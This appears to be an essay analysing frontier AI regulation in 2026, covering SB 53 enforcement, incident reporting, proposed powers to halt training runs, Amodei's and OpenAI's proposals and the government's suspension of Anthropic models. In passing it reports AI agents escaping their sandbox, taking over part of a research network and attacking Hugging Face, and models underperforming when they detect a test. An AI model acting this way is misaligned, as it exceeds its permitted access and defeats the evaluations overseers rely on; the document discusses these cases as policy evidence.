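Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. Fortune (2026) explains that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to the Midas Project, GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk threshold, but OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing it. OpenAI disputed the accusation.

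The case shows the value of making companies publish their rules, because outsiders could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it seemed to have done. But they could not inspect the safeguards to settle the matter, and only the attorney general can take OpenAI to court under SB 53.

The California Attorney General said in September that he was monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, reports that the Attorney General's team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. As of early December, the Attorney General does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53. That is weak evidence about whether companies are complying, because the law is less than a year old and investigations are slow. Enforcement in New York and Illinois has not begun, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose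 models only since 2 August 2026.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California is implementing SB 53 a year after it passed. It describes the law as a response to the dilemma that rules adopted too early may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. Companies design and disclose their own safeguards, and government bodies check their claims.

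This is more favourable than the view of Americans for Responsible Innovation, but *Trust but Verify* also concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. A law meant to gather evidence has a serious gap if it does not require a report of the best-known AI incident of its first year.

The study's contributors know the subject well, partly because they work in the field. Since contributing, one has joined the state emergency office that receives incident reports and another has joined Anthropic, while one of the study's advisers now works at OpenAI. These moves do not discredit the study.

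From 1 January 2027, California must publish yearly totals of the critical safety incidents that its emergency office has reviewed. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that little went wrong or that the definition excluded most of what did. The state's Department of Technology must review some of the law's definitions every year, including those that determine which models and developers it covers. The definition of a critical safety incident is not among them, so lawmakers would have to take up any change to it themselves.

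### Proposals to widen the laws

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It was the first major AI developer to do so, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Its proposed definition of a serious incident includes conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

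That definition would cover the stolen hospital records in the example, even if nobody was hurt. It matters more than the proposal to include models in training. SB 53 already partly addresses the risks of internal use, and the attack on Hugging Face escaped the reporting rule mainly because it did too little damage. The proposed definition would still miss some warning signs, such as the incident on 19 July when agents took over part of OpenAI's own research network, because the secrets they read belonged mainly to OpenAI. OpenAI separately proposes stronger protection against models that get around internal security, but if developers also had to report such cases, the state would learn of trouble before an outsider was harmed.

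Other proposals would change who checks the developers. A Massachusetts Senate provision on independent evaluators and California's proposed Assure Act had not become law by early December 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which surveys state, federal and industry plans, cautions that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very hard to design. Requiring more assessments will not solve that problem, so lawmakers have a reason to give evaluators access to records and monitoring systems too.

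### State laws and a national standard

Companies often object that they will have to follow different rules in every state. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, calls New York's law another unique state standard, citing its 72-hour deadline. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says a common model is emerging, since all three states use much the same definitions, thresholds and structure.

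The second description fits the current laws better. A developer can meet all three deadlines by sending its report to every state within 72 hours, and it can use most of the same framework everywhere. Some requirements are duplicated: large developers must register with New York every two years and with Illinois every year, and pay a share of each state's cost of running its system. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, this is a minor burden. But New York's new office can add its own reporting rules, and other states may follow California less closely.

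A federal law could replace some of these state requirements. All three states let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following a designated federal rule that is at least about as strict. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois also expects any federal substitute to match its requirements on reducing catastrophic risk and on independent audits. A company could not use a weaker federal rule to avoid the Illinois audit unless Congress overrode the state's law.

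Congress could do that, and a national standard modelled on SB 53 would then leave developers with less scrutiny than they will face in Illinois. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but the dispute continued. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much stricter federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit their most advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme. It had not become law by early December 2026, and any bill that the current Congress does not pass will expire when the next one begins on 3 January 2027.

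## Should governments be able to stop an AI project?

The strictest form of oversight is an authority that can forbid or halt a training run. State laws on frontier AI give officials no such power. But in June 2026 the US government used export controls, which Congress created for other purposes, to make Anthropic withdraw two models from the market. Governments can already stop some AI work, but they have no settled rules for when to do so, what evidence to require, or how a developer can appeal.

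### How a halt would work

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to agents that had left their sandbox. If such an authority had existed then, and the law had required the staff to report this at once, their report would have been the trigger. A law could also use other triggers, such as a failed safety test or a model reaching a certain level of ability.

Officials would then know that agents were outside their limits, but not what the agents might do next. If officials had to show that serious harm was more likely than not, they would nearly always act too late. Suppose a one-week halt costs the developer $50 million and would prevent a break-in that costs its victims $10 billion. The halt is worth ordering if the chance of the break-in is above 0.5%. A six-month halt at the same weekly rate would cost $1.3 billion, so the chance would have to be above 13%. This is a reason to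 let officials order a short halt on slight but credible evidence, and to require much more evidence before they can extend it.

The law would also have to settle who bears the burden of proof. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, while in a criminal case the prosecutor must prove guilt. An AI developer holds nearly all the evidence about its own systems, so after a known escape it is reasonable to require the developer to show that it has closed the route the system used. The developer should not have to prove that no other route exists, because nobody could prove that.

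The halt has to stay in force during an appeal, or the run might finish before the hearing. In return, the developer should get a quick decision from someone other than the official who gave the order. The order should also state what evidence would end the halt. Otherwise officials could keep a project closed indefinitely or reopen it without good reason.

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a large developer to take action proportionate to an incident, up to shutting down a system. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and records. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would be denied if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The developer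 would also have 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, which is more than a third of the daily revenue of a developer that takes in $20 billion a year.

The bill sets no standard of proof and no rule for restarting. The Secretary could act only after determining that an incident had occurred, not when one seemed likely. The actions the bill lists concern systems in use rather than training. The bill also excludes incidents in "structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the attack on Hugging Face did not count. This exclusion appears in a draft dated 13 July, before the public knew about the attack.

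### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei's position grew stricter during 2026. In June, he compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and argued that the government should be able to block the deployment of dangerous models. By November, he wanted the government to be able to block training too.

In September, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two developments had since alarmed him. AI had become much better at helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

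Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law on 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in detail:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test and audit frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use under a "well-defined administrative process".
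3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier developer with roughly an employee's access.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people. For example, developers might have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve later ones.
5. The law would moderate the pace at which the whole industry's models become more capable.

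For the fifth principle, Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that developers use to make models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei now prefers to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh notes that the second and fifth principles together come close to "a license to train". Capability thresholds are harder to check than limits on computing power, because inspectors can count chips, but a model may perform below its ability when it detects a test.

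Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that developers can build it safely. The last claim rests on a belief that developers can control the AI, which a regulator should not accept on his word alone.

He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both points but considers even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate". Whether Congress will act is uncertain. Stanton quotes one professor who expects President Trump to veto any such bill and another who thinks Republicans may be willing to cooperate.

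### OpenAI's thresholds and the employees' letter

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

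OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, a simple score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. A model could therefore become more dangerous while its score stayed the same. OpenAI's proposed test for the first threshold, whether people can still monitor what the model does, is closer to what the public needs to know.

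Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that OpenAI's plan does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or say what happens to a company that breaks the rules. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and mentions that its own pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage. That is a good argument for rules that bind every company, but any company could leave a voluntary agreement.

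In July, Constantin reports, 1,134 people at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the United States to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They requested the means to slow down rather than an immediate halt, which was more modest than Amodei's later proposal. But without such tools, a government that ordered a slowdown might not be able to tell who was obeying.

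### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also decided not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable models in the first 14 days after training it. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days and describes Anthropic's own steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

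The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its rivals have not stopped. In September, Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but by this forecast the delay would provide less than 1% of even one year.

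The delay could still be useful, because six weeks of security work could prevent a theft of the weights, whether or not it changes when dangerous models arrive. But the forecast, like Gan's model, supports the case for a rule that covers every developer.

### Eighteen days in June

As the US government's first step, President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for a voluntary security review before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says the White House had cut the planned review period from 90 days to 30. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) adds that the National Security Agency would run classified tests. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

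Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no specific reasons. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it could not reliably check each user's nationality.

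The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. CyberScoop traces the concern to a report from Amazon. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak had exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. If that is true, the order was a serious overreaction, but Anthropic was not neutral.

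Officials and the company then negotiated. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. But *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) says it was unclear what technical or policy changes the company had made to meet the government's concerns, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models became safer or the government changed its mind.

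OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, but it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). By mid-July the administration was also deciding which companies could have early access to new models, according to two people cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. But the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had written publicly that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

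These events show that a government can act fast. The order took two models away from the public within hours, while California's lawsuit against OpenAI may take years. In an emergency, acting that fast could prevent a disaster. But the order came after Fable 5 had reached a huge number of users, so stopping it was far more disruptive than a review before release would have been.

The secrecy is harder to defend. In a 26 June post, *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. In August officials finished a framework for reviewing models but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who could read it. Officials have good reason to hide the details of a jailbreak that others might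 copy, but they could still publish the standard a model has to meet and show the sensitive evidence to a judge.

Anthropic also had a long-running dispute with the administration. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* supports government oversight of truly dangerous models but calls this the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary, came after release, and might have been an attack on a disliked company. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is critical too, but accepts that the action may have been legitimate. With a published standard and a prompt hearing, people would not have to guess whether it was.

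The government also focused on releases. A review before release would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later, because they were part of an internal test. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has since called for mandatory incident reports, more information about internal use, and clearly defined government powers to respond before the next major incident.

### Six objections

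David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Rich companies can afford licences and audits, but these requirements may keep smaller competitors out. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for the plan outside Anthropic.

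Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. A capability threshold would also restrict the leading company first. The danger to competition is greater if the agency is slow, because a newcomer that waited six months for a licence might run out of money while the leader sold a model that was already licensed.

Dave Karpf (2026) thinks AI companies should not be designing the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that Amodei could revise them whenever they got in the company's way. Supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and backs them with heavy fines. Karpf doubts that outside evaluators would stay independent at a company that offers entry-level staff around $400,000, because many would eventually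 want to work there.

Karpf wrote in September. In his November essay, Amodei asks for binding law and writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". This answers the charge that he wants companies to police themselves, but not the worry about who drafts the law. Legislators can use a company's proposal as evidence without adopting its wording, and can ask its rivals and critics where the loopholes are.

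Officials may also know too little to decide well. Amodei concedes in his June essay that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and that by the time a technology's effects are clear, they may be difficult to manage. Officials are also short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for CAISI, a federal body, to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the rule's effectiveness would be limited by CAISI's staff and tools.

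If the developer has to make the case for safety, however, an official can judge that case without understanding the model better than the developer does. The official mainly has to recognise claims that the evidence does not support. Hiring enough people to do this for about five frontier developers is much easier than hiring enough to inspect a whole industry. A government could still hire good experts and ignore them, as the FAA sometimes did before the 737 MAX crashes.

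The fourth objection is that even brilliant officials could abuse their power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue could extract concessions, including limits on a model's output. The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holding back one company's model while a competitor his family had invested in released its own.

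These are strong arguments against a secret and informal power, which is roughly what the United States has now. A law could require officials to publish their reasons, give companies a prompt court hearing, and let Congress overturn an order. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) proposes building free speech protections into any licensing system, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. A president determined to punish a company might still find a way, but a judge would have a definite standard to check the order against.

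Delaying AI also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If AI would bring steady benefits over 50 years, a three-month delay loses 0.5% of them. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing them all by more than half a percentage point. This favours short halts when the danger is serious. But people who die during the delay don't benefit from the lower risk, and the losses from repeated halts add up. A halt should therefore stop only the dangerous work and leave existing models available to doctors and scientists.

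The last objection is that work would move to rival countries or less careful projects. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, warns that American restrictions could let Chinese companies win. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If a 90-day wait delayed American developers by the full 90 days and didn't slow Chinese developers at all, it would shorten that lead by a quarter to a half.

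Amodei's answer is to slow China too, by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, protecting weights, and cracking down on distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another's output. This might preserve the lead for a while, but it would not ensure that Chinese developers are careful. Amodei also wants the two countries to coordinate on safety, which is harder but would address the risk of carelessness directly.

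Work can also shift within a country. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the August framework exempts American models that anyone can download from review. The exemption spares smaller developers some trouble, but it rewards companies for releasing powerful models in a form that nobody can recall. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. If a model is too dangerous to publish this way, officials have to stop its release beforehand.

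### One project instead of many

A government could also grant no licenses and put the most dangerous work into a single project, run by one state or jointly by several. In the participating countries, this would end the race between companies and the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic developer decides for everyone.

But somebody still has to check the people in charge. The table adds a regulator to the earlier example, in which each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous step safe. The regulator has the same error rate, and all the errors are independent. Where there is a regulator, nobody may take the step without its approval.

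| Arrangement | Chance that the dangerous step goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Five companies, no regulator | 41% |
| One project, no outside check | 10% |
| Five companies, one regulator | 4% |
| One project, one regulator | 1% |

A single project with no outside check is safer than five unsupervised companies but more than twice as dangerous as five supervised ones. A single project with a truly independent regulator is the safest of these arrangements. If the regulator repeats the project's own judgement, the risk goes back up to 10%.

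That independence would be hard to achieve in a national project. The same government would own the project and appoint its supervisors. It would also want to beat foreign rivals, so the race would continue between countries. The shuttle programme was a state project too, and its safety staff were not independent enough to correct NASA's managers. Secrecy makes the problem worse. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was kept secret from most of Congress. He argues that people who make such risky decisions should seek the broadest legitimate authority they can.

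An international project could have better checks, because governments that distrust one another have good reason to inspect its work closely. They also have reasons to steal that work, and if each had a veto, they might block safe steps as well as dangerous ones. Reaching an agreement could take years, while developers release new models every few months.

Any single project would also concentrate power. Altman and Brockman argue that commercial competition helps prevent this, and their argument is sound, although OpenAI benefits from it. Competitors can also warn one another, as OpenAI's disclosure in July seems to have done for Anthropic. The leaders of a single project would have no other developer whose failures could prompt them to look for their own.
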